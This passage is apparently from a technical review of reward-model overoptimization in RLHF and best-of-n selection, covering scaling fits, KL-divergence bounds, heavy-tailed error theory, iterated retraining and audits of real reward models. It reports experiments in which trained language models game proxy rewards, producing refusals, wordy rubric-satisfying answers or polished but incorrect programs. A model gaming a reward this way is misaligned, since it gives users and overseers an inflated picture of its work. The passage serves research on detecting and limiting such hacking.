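This holds for every *t*, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Gaining two standard deviations therefore takes at least 2 nats, however good the reward model is.

The bound from *M* starts by counting outputs. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs, and on average at most 2*pM* of them suit a given prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other output, so its expected reward is still μ. Even a perfect selector can therefore do no better than picking the best suitable output among those compared. Let *Z* be the amount by which that output's reward exceeds μ, or zero if none exceeds it. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all the suitable compared outputs, and its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The exponential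 of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the previous inequality with log(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*, so the same minimization gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies.

### What the fits can predict

To test the law, the researchers fitted the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any tested *n* against *M*. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log *M* explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to √*M* or *M* fitted much worse, at 80% and 57%. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, log *M* fitted this proxy slightly better than √log *M* (95.4% against 95.1%). With exact labels,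 √log *M* fitted better for the two larger proxies, by a statistically significant margin.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log *M* only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, as *M* grows from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, √log *M* plotted against log *M* deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. The formulas would still differ only modestly at 30 million comparisons, a hundred times more, where the peak would have risen by a further 59% of its earlier increase under √log *M* and 74% under log *M*. A developer deciding whether to pay for more comparisons could use either formula.

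These results support the law more strongly than a good fit alone would, because the researchers derived its shape from theory instead of choosing the formula that fitted best. The law also held even though the gold rewards they examined did not follow bell curves. But they fitted each line to all ten dataset sizes, so they did not forecast the peak for a large dataset from smaller ones. They also enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, going from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

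The bigger limitation for early warning is that the experiments tested the height of the peak but not its location. The researchers found each peak by calculating the gold reward across the whole range of *n* and picking the highest value. A developer who could do that would already know where to stop. Curves can also peak at the same height in different places. In the earlier worked example for best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaked at 0.75 after 6.3 nats. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.03, it would reach the same peak after 25 nats.

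The study gives a rule for where to stop, letting *K* grow like log(*pM*), but the researchers never fitted or tested it. Using it would require a value for *p*, the overlap between the answers that suit different prompts, which they treat as a stylized quantity and do not measure. If *K* equaled log(*pM*) exactly, the rule would put the stopping point for 300,000 comparisons at about 800,000 draws for *p* = 1, about 8,000 for *p* = 0.01 and about 80 for *p* = 0.0001. Under the rule, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons should raise the best *K* by log 500, or 6.2 nats, whatever the value of *p*. Researchers could check this prediction on the same kind of curves.

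The theory also doesn't predict when the gold reward will fall, because in its construction the gold reward never does. To show that a proxy can come close to the upper bound, the researchers use the posterior mean, which scores each output at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. An output that appears in no comparison gets the average score, μ. Whatever this proxy selects, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward, so a larger KL budget cannot lower either, and the gold reward levels off at a ceiling. Trained reward models can score unfamiliar outputs far above the average, and the theorem leaves out that error. The theorem limits how much a developer can gain from a dataset, but the advice that too large a *K* risks overoptimization doesn't follow from it.

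### Retraining the reward model along the way

Developers often collect new comparisons of the optimized model's outputs and retrain the reward model before optimizing further. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit. They divided the total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model. If every round follows the same curve, the total gold reward is

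$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

so retraining adds βd log *k*. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues warn that it can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the formula fails at very short distances.

This prediction is optimistic because it implies no diminishing returns from extra rounds. If each round can move the policy as far as a single round's turning point, *k* rounds can move it *k* times as far and produce *k* times the gain in gold reward. Four rounds would therefore quadruple the best achievable gain.

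In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, using proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the most reliable version, they restarted from the original language model each round and trained the new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. After one round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive in that range, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

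Part of that improvement came from more data, since the fourth reward model learned from four rounds of comparisons. But Wolf and colleagues also saw a substantial improvement when they used only the newest comparisons, so fresh outputs helped even without a larger dataset.

These results agree with the direction of the 2022 prediction but don't test its size, because each round restarted from the original model and so the distances don't add up as the formula assumes. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's model, which is closer to what the formula assumes. The model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs. This was a harsh test, because every round ran for 6,000 steps and could go far past its turning point. Still, it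 shows that a new reward model does not make an overoptimized language model as good as a fresh one, so a developer can't assume that α and β will stay the same.

Retraining might even make the coefficients worse. Each new reward model trains on the language model's outputs, and Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this loop mathematically in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They show that an optimizer that accounted for retraining would maximize the proxy reward plus a correction for how its outputs will change the next reward model. They argue that this correction steers it away from outputs that the proxy overrates. Standard training omits the correction, so the language model exploits the proxy's errors, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce them. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found this particularly likely when the reward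 model was too simple to represent true quality. Their proofs assume that retraining has a single best solution, which large neural networks do not guarantee. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds may protect against this somewhat, which would fit the success of pooled data in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

### Larger language models and other tasks

In the 2022 experiments, language models of two sizes reached their turning points at almost the same KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a different kind of training. An AI grader, called a verifier, checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the proxy reward is the weighted share of criteria it judges satisfied. The researchers used the consensus of three stronger AI judges as the gold reward. Every 25 training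 steps, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% for a 7-billion-parameter language model. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models earned higher gold rewards, but a similar share of their new gains was false. With a stronger verifier, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Verifier quality therefore mattered much more than model size, which fits the 2022 result.

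The turning point was less regular. With the weak verifier, the gold reward peaked at step 250 for the smallest model, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest. The largest model's run ended there, so it may not have reached its turning point. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting, so some of the difference may be chance. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments with reasoning reward models, by contrast, the largest language model peaked first. A developer cannot yet predict whether a larger model will reach its turning point in more or fewer training steps than a smaller one.

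Another measurement tracked the gold reward's peak at all three model sizes. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the language model the criteria for a prompt, had it write ten answers, and then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the criteria. This gap narrows as the model learns to do what the criteria ask for without seeing them. It was smallest at the gold reward's peak for the two smaller models and 75 steps before it for the largest. The calculation needs no outside judges. But a developer can recognize the smallest gap only after it has begun to widen again, so the method mostly detects a turning point rather than forecasting one. It would still help the developer choose which saved version to keep.

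*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from size. The models could interpret images and were trained to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One proxy reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favored refusals. A larger AI model judged how often the trained models hacked this reward and compared their answers with the ones they gave before reinforcement learning.

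| Language model | Hacking rate, structure-only reward | Hacking rate, reward that also checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of the answers from the model trained on the structure-only reward were worse than before. Extrapolating from small models can also be misleading. If the hacking rate under that reward had kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling of model size as it did from 2 to 8 billion parameters, it would have been about 9% at 32 billion, half the rate the researchers observed.

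Yao and colleagues also compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms under an extreme reward that favored one exact refusal phrase. With the smallest model, DAPO led to hacking in 67% of outputs, far more than GRPO, a widely used alternative. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO's rate was 45.5%, slightly lower than GRPO's. A developer who compared the algorithms only on the smallest model would have rejected the algorithm that produced the least hacking on the larger one.

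The results also depended on the prompts. With the structure-only reward and the smallest model, the hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% when the researchers included ambiguous cases. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the share of new credits that were false under the weak verifier started at 39% for medical questions and 63% for science questions. Coefficients measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and training method.

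A forecast also depends on what the developer counts as the gold reward. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the proxy reward stayed close to the criteria-based gold reward, so a curve fitted to that gold reward would have given the developer no reason to stop training. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the written criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier.

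## Why a rising curve may not show where it will turn

A developer who fits α and β early in a new run can misplace the turning point even if the formula is exactly right, because small errors in the coefficients can shift the predicted turning point a lot. The formula may also stop holding for the small share of outputs with the highest proxy rewards, which early measurements barely sample.

### Small errors in the coefficients

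In reinforcement learning, the formula puts the turning point at a KL divergence of $e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}$ nats. That is about 55 nats if α/β is 3 and about 99 nats if it is 3.3, so a 10% error in the ratio moves the turning point by about 80%. Best-of-*n* is less sensitive because the ratio isn't in an exponent, and the same error moves a peak from 6 nats to about 7.3 nats. But KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so this still changes the best *n* from about 1,100 to 3,900.

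A 10% error is easy to make with points from before the peak. Dividing the best-of-*n* formula by *d* gives

$$\frac{R(d)}{d} = \alpha - \beta d$$

which is a straight line with slope −β. Early measurements cover only a short stretch of this line, so they fix its height much better than its slope. A quarter of the way to the turning point, the β term has removed only an eighth of the gain αd, and a 10% change in β alters the gold reward by about 1.4%.

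An error in α can also hide an error in β. Consider two invented best-of-*n* curves, one with α = 0.60 and β = 0.12, the other with α = 0.58 and β = 0.10. Up to *n* = 12, halfway to the first curve's peak, they differ by at most 0.007 standard deviations of gold reward. Averaging over 10,000 prompts would leave a standard error of about 0.01, too large to tell them apart. Yet the first curve peaks at about 1,400 draws and the second at about 12,000.

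For reinforcement learning, the corresponding line is α − β log *d*, so the measurements need to cover a wide range of log *d*. A curve with an α/β ratio of 3.3 can stay within 3% of a curve with a ratio of 3 from 1 nat to 9 nats. Adding measurements closer to the start doesn't help, because the formula is wrong there. Measurements near the turning point help most, but they leave the least time to act.

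If the formula is right, moderate errors in the stopping point lose little of the gain, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. A developer who stopped a reinforcement-learning run at 99 nats instead of 55 would lose between 5% and 6% of the peak gain. A larger error, such as mistaking a ratio of 3 for 4, would put the stopping point at about 400 nats, where, according to the formula, the whole gain would be gone. These estimates assume that the real decline is as gradual as the fitted one.

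### Best-of-*n* as an average over ranks

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the decline without assuming a formula for the curve. As in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-*n*, each output gets a rank *u* between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of outputs at rank *u*. The best of *n* draws has rank density $n u^{n-1}$, so its average quality is

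$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Under this identity, which Gui and colleagues credit to earlier work, best-of-*n* quality is an average over all ranks, weighted more toward the top as *n* grows. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1.1% of outputs half the time, and with 10,000 draws, it comes from the top 0.007% half the time. An ordinary accuracy test gives these outputs almost no weight.

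The same approach gives the value of one more draw:

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

A new draw changes the result only if it beats the current best. The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first *n* draws all rank below *u* and the new one ranks above it. When this happens, the winner's rank moves past *u*, and the result changes by however much *Q* rises or falls there. The factor is never negative, so extra draws can lower average quality only if *Q* falls somewhere as rank rises. The factor is largest at *u* = *n*/(*n* + 1), so for large *n* the fall has to be among the top ranks. A decline at *n* = 1,000 mostly reflects falling quality around the top 0.1%.

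Gui and colleagues also prove that *V* never has more turns than *Q*. If quality rises with rank and then falls once, best-of-*n* has a single peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first draw that doesn't help. But an average over easy and hard prompts may turn several times, so this stopping rule could end the search too early.

### Defects too rare to notice

Suppose two reward models have identical quality curves except among the top share δ of outputs. Their best-of-*n* results can differ only if at least one draw lands in that share, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^*n*. The difference in average quality is therefore at most

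$$(\text{highest quality} - \text{lowest quality}) \times \left(1 - (1-\delta)^n\right)$$

A defect in the top 1 in 10,000 outputs can change the result by at most 1% of the quality range at *n* = 100, but by up to 63% at *n* = 10,000.

For example, suppose an output's quality equals its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 in 10,000 outputs under the defective reward model are worthless.

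| *n* | Average quality without the defect | Average quality with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.368 |

With the defect, the curve rises until *n* is about 100 and then falls. A developer who stopped measuring there would see a curve that looks healthy but is one percentage point lower than it would be without the defect. They would have no defect-free curve to compare it with, and testing more prompts would reduce the noise but not provide one.

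Gui and colleagues generalize this. For any number of draws *K* and any margin of error, however small, some other quality curve gives the same best-of-*n* results up to *K*, within that margin, but eventually falls back to the average quality of a random output. A pool of *K* outputs per prompt therefore cannot guarantee that a larger *n* is safe.

The theorem does not show how common such defects are. Gao and colleagues extended their best-of-*n* experiment from 1,000 draws to 60,000, where a hidden defect could have made the prediction badly wrong. A defect in the top 1 in 60,000 outputs could have changed the result by at most 1.7% of the quality range at 1,000 draws and at most 63% at 60,000. The formula still held, so those reward models probably had no large defect of this kind.

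Reinforcement learning can go much further into the tail. By the arithmetic that puts the top 1% of outputs at 4.6 nats, a model at 20 nats could produce only outputs that the starting model would produce once in 500 million draws. No sample of practical size from the starting model would show how good those outputs are.

### How errors shape the upper tail

Whether quality falls among the top ranks depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error, and quality has a maximum. If a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong answer has quality 0, a wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a right answer needs an error of 9. A score of 10 is therefore good evidence of a right answer only if errors of 9 are much more common than errors of 10.

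With Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, this advantage grows with the score, so answers with extreme scores are almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, each additional unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond some point a higher score doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that an answer is right. The chances below come from their formula, assuming half of all answers are right.

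| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Best-of-*n* therefore keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors and eventually returns to the starting average with heavy-tailed errors. The heavy-tailed column uses Student's *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom; fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. For right-or-wrong answers like these, the best *n* is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors lowers these peaks but hardly changes the *n* at which they occur. In this model, a developer who knew the shape of the error tail could predict the turning point quite well.

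But that shape can be hard to learn from typical outputs. If a tiny share of errors is heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, best-of-*n* still eventually returns to the starting average. Halving that share doubles the number of draws over which the curve looks unaffected.

Gui and colleagues checked the theory with simulated scores in 162 settings, which combined nine kinds of error, three distributions of quality and six levels of correlation between score and quality. They ran best-of-*n* up to 512 draws. In the 54 settings with their main distribution of quality, which was uniform, the best-of-*n* curve declined in all 24 that had Student errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom and in none of the other 30. By the theorem, Student errors with 30 degrees of freedom must also bring the curve down eventually, but it was still rising at 512 draws.

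A closer correlation between score and quality delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced the later drop by 40%. Since these simulated scores were built to follow the model, the results show how early a decline can appear but not how often real reward models suffer one. (In an audit of real reward models, Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare.)

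Real errors may also be larger for some outputs than for others, and then even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than random choice. Suppose scores average 1 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. If half of all answers are right, an answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being right, but the chance falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at 5. Only about one answer in 400 scores above 4, so a developer who sampled a few dozen answers would rarely see the problem.

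Gui and colleagues prove that, in this situation, increasingly strong selection eventually favors outputs from the quality level with the largest errors, because at a high enough score the spread of the errors matters more than the difference in average scores. They ran 12 more simulations to test this. Best-of-*n* did best at the full 512 draws in all six settings where errors were largest on good outputs. It declined in four of the six where errors were largest on bad outputs, and in the worst case it ended below random selection. One of the simulated reward models that failed had ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

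### What a KL penalty cannot rule out

Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the language model away from such extremes, but Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty cannot guarantee this when errors are heavy-tailed. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so Gaussian and Laplace errors are both light-tailed.

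Their proof constructs a model that exploits the tail cheaply. The model behaves almost exactly like the starting model but produces outputs with proxy rewards above a high threshold *t* with a total probability of *c*/*t*. However high the threshold, these rare outputs add at least about *c* to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X > t)}$$

where *P*(*X* > *t*) is the probability that the starting model's output exceeds the threshold.

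Suppose this probability is 1/*t*³ and *c* is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new model produces extreme outputs 1% of the time instead of one time in a billion, and its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.2 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it produces them 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is less than 0.003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more in both cases. If the tail were exponential instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

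Almost all of the model's outputs are the same as before, so true quality barely changes while the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It would make KL divergence useless for forecasting, since two models with the same KL divergence from the starting model could exploit the proxy to very different degrees.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. An output that the starting model produces once in a billion draws is hard to discover, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which could leave room for real improvement. They also note that a bounded reward removes the problem, although it can cause others. For instance, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

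Another option is to penalize Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case and whose higher orders weight large increases in probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the lower threshold and 16.1 for the higher one, so the penalty rises with more extreme exploitation instead of falling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

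### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no maximum, then true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This seems to conflict with the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, because the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is wrong, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make outputs worse. They add that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors where the open ones do not.

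Kwa and colleagues give a small example of how much independence matters. Quality follows a bell curve, and the proxy has error only for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. That error is Gaussian and averages zero at every quality level, so the proxy is unbiased, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from these middling outputs when their errors are large and positive. They put the eventual average quality at zero, the starting average. It should actually be one standard deviation higher, because the best of the middling outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either value, average quality no longer improves without limit.

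*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and works through two cases.

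In one case, quality and error are jointly Gaussian, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold *m*, average quality is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

If quality varies more than error does, *a* + *c* is positive, and quality keeps rising with the threshold whatever the covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because quality still rises even though the correlation between proxy and quality among the selected outputs shrinks toward zero. Joint Gaussian errors can't produce a turning point, because expected quality is a linear function of the proxy reward, so if it falls at all, it falls from the start.

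Majka and El-Mhamdi's abstract overstates this result by applying it to light tails in general. Their proof covers jointly Gaussian variables, whose errors have the same spread at every quality level. In the earlier example, the wrong answers have larger Gaussian errors, which are also light-tailed, yet the chance of a right answer falls at high scores.

In the other case, errors are heavy-tailed and depend on quality, with worse outputs tending to have larger errors. Quality is never negative and averages 1. As the threshold *m* rises, the average quality of the selected outputs falls toward zero, the worst possible value, in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$. Here *b* describes the error tail instead of a variance, and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that, surprisingly, quality falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold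 is 10, the selected outputs' average quality is about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and 0.001 for *b* = 4.

However, that comparison holds the threshold fixed, and a lighter tail leaves fewer outputs above it. In this example, the share of outputs above a high threshold is also about $1/m^{b-1}$. The top 1% of outputs therefore have an average quality of about 0.01 for any *b*, and the top 0.1% about 0.001. Because best-of-*n* depends only on how outputs rank, a lighter tail would not make the quality of its selections deteriorate noticeably sooner.

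### Which assumptions a developer can check

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from the work of El-Mhamdi and colleagues that the breaking point can't be located in advance. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal mathematically, so nobody can know the tail of the error either. They therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI systems.

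A forecast needs an assumption about the tail, and a rising curve alone cannot justify one. But people can judge a particular answer without a mathematical definition of quality, and their judgments of high-scoring answers are evidence about the tail. Developers can therefore test some assumptions, at least as far up the ranks as they have sampled.

Gui and colleagues suggest a test for tasks with checkable answers. The developer collects the scores of wrong answers and plots the logarithm of the share that exceeds each score. If errors are independent of quality, this plot directly shows the tail of the error distribution. A line that steepens suggests Gaussian errors, a straight line suggests Laplace errors, and a line that flattens suggests heavy tails. The developer can also compare how often right and wrong answers reach each high score, which doesn't require independence.

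Without true scores, researchers can examine only the proxy rewards. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat were approximately Gaussian, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked Gaussian. Starling's scores for random strings were more ambiguous, with a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian's. Kwa and colleagues give this last result less weight because a trained language model is a more realistic starting point than random text.

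They also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly, using a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best string they found was extremely improbable under Llama. Producing it 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average proxy reward by less than 0.03, so it was an inefficient way to increase the reward.

These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for Starling, but a sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about outputs rarer than 1 in 16,000, and the search could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The tests also measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues reasonably argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, but even light-tailed errors can cause a decline if they are larger on bad outputs.

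*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the proxy rewards is for each prompt, and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. The method did better than fixed selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences across a range of models.

For plain best-of-*n*, though, developers can't tell from the shape of the score distribution alone whether quality will fall, because taking the logarithm of a positive reward can turn a heavy tail into a light one without changing which output scores highest. A developer who wants to know what happens at *n* = 10,000 needs to know the true quality of outputs that rank near the top 1 in 10,000. Finding them requires many draws, but the reward model can score those automatically, so people need to judge only the few at the top.

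## Finding the turning point from a limited sample of true scores

To measure the true quality of best-of-1,000, a developer can draw 1,000 outputs for each of 400 prompts, let the reward model pick a winner for each prompt, and have people rate the 400 winners. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.05. The result should hold for new prompts of the same kind, but only at *n* = 1,000, so it doesn't show what happens at larger *n*. Researchers have proposed ways to learn more from such ratings, or to replace some of them with assumptions.

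### Calculating the best *n*

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the turning point from one set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. As before, let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of outputs at proxy rank *u*, so that best-of-*n* quality is the average of *Q*(*u*) weighted by $n u^{n-1}$. At the peak, the derivative of this average with respect to *n* is zero:

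$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is positive for roughly the top 1/*n* of ranks and negative for the rest. If quality were the same at every rank, the positive and negative parts would cancel. Increasing *n* therefore helps as long as the outputs in the top 1/*n* are better, under this weighting, than those below them.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the integral from the sample, and searches for the *n* that makes it zero. The developer calibrates once and applies the result to later prompts.

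In the worked example, an output's quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is its rank. Quality is highest at rank 0.92 and zero at rank 1. If the best possible output scores 1, a random output scores 0.19 on average. The average score under best-of-*n* peaks at 0.68 when *n* is 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at *n* = 80.

With real data, HedgeTune can find a turning point only within the sampled range. If a developer has 100 outputs per prompt, an estimated turning point at *n* = 1,000 would depend on outputs that nobody sampled.

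Searching for a single zero also assumes a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that for any bounded true reward, best-of-*n* quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too strong. Suppose outputs are worthless in the bottom half of the ranks, good from there to the 90th percentile, worthless again up to the 99.9th percentile, and good in the top 0.1%. If good outputs have quality 1 and worthless ones 0, the averages are:

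| *n* | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 45 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 |

The curve turns twice. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with *n*. The theorem of Gui and colleagues described earlier guarantees that the curve has a single peak only if *Q* has a single peak. In practice, a developer with a labeled sample can calculate the whole best-of-*n* curve and pick its highest point.

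Khalaf and colleagues' largest experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, with an existing reward model as the gold model. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without noise in a quarter of the labels. Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. With some proxies, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best *n* was 1. With others, it fell or stayed flat at small and medium *n* and then rose, which the researchers call reward grokking. A developer who tested only small values of *n* would have rejected those proxies too soon.

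Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that picks randomly among the *n* outputs, giving higher-scoring ones a larger chance. With a well-chosen setting, it reached about the same peak as best-of-*n* and then stayed nearly level as *n* grew. But they do not report choosing a setting on some prompts and testing it on others. Their results show that good settings exist, but not how reliably a developer could find one in advance.

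### An audit of real reward models

Gui and colleagues ran such a test on public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers: mathematics, science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Four language models from 2024 had written the answers, 32 for each prompt. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers with the share among all 32. A negative difference means the top four were correct less often than answers picked at random.

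The six pairs with a negative difference were all on the programming task. The table shows how often each of these reward models ranked a correct program above an incorrect one, and how much accuracy fell between the best *n* and *n* = 32.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best *n* | Fall by *n* = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
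| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six models, including one with 340 billion parameters, picking a program at random worked better than any selection. The top-ranked incorrect programs tended to look polished. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax and documentation, but less often included examples or tests.

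To find out whether a developer could have used this information, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pair into two halves. If the top answers in one half were worse than average, they chose the best *n* from that half as a cap and measured its effect on the other half. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total, and a cap reliably helped in nine of them.

They compared three ways to predict these nine cases by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The quality of the top four answers had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the highest proxy scores, which requires no true labels, had an AUC of 0.355. Its margin of error included 0.5, so there is no good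 evidence that it was useful for prediction.

Ranking accuracy did so well because the failing reward models were near or below chance on programming, so an ordinary accuracy test on that task would have caught them. A reward model that ranks typical outputs well and goes wrong only on the top ones is more worrying. Gui and colleagues built a simulated example with 83% accuracy. None of the six real failures was of this kind, so the audit can't show whether measuring the top answers would catch such a model better than ordinary accuracy does.

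Capping *n* improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs and 9.2 points across the six bad pairs, so almost all of the gain came from those six. A softer selection rule, tuned on the same halves, did about as well.

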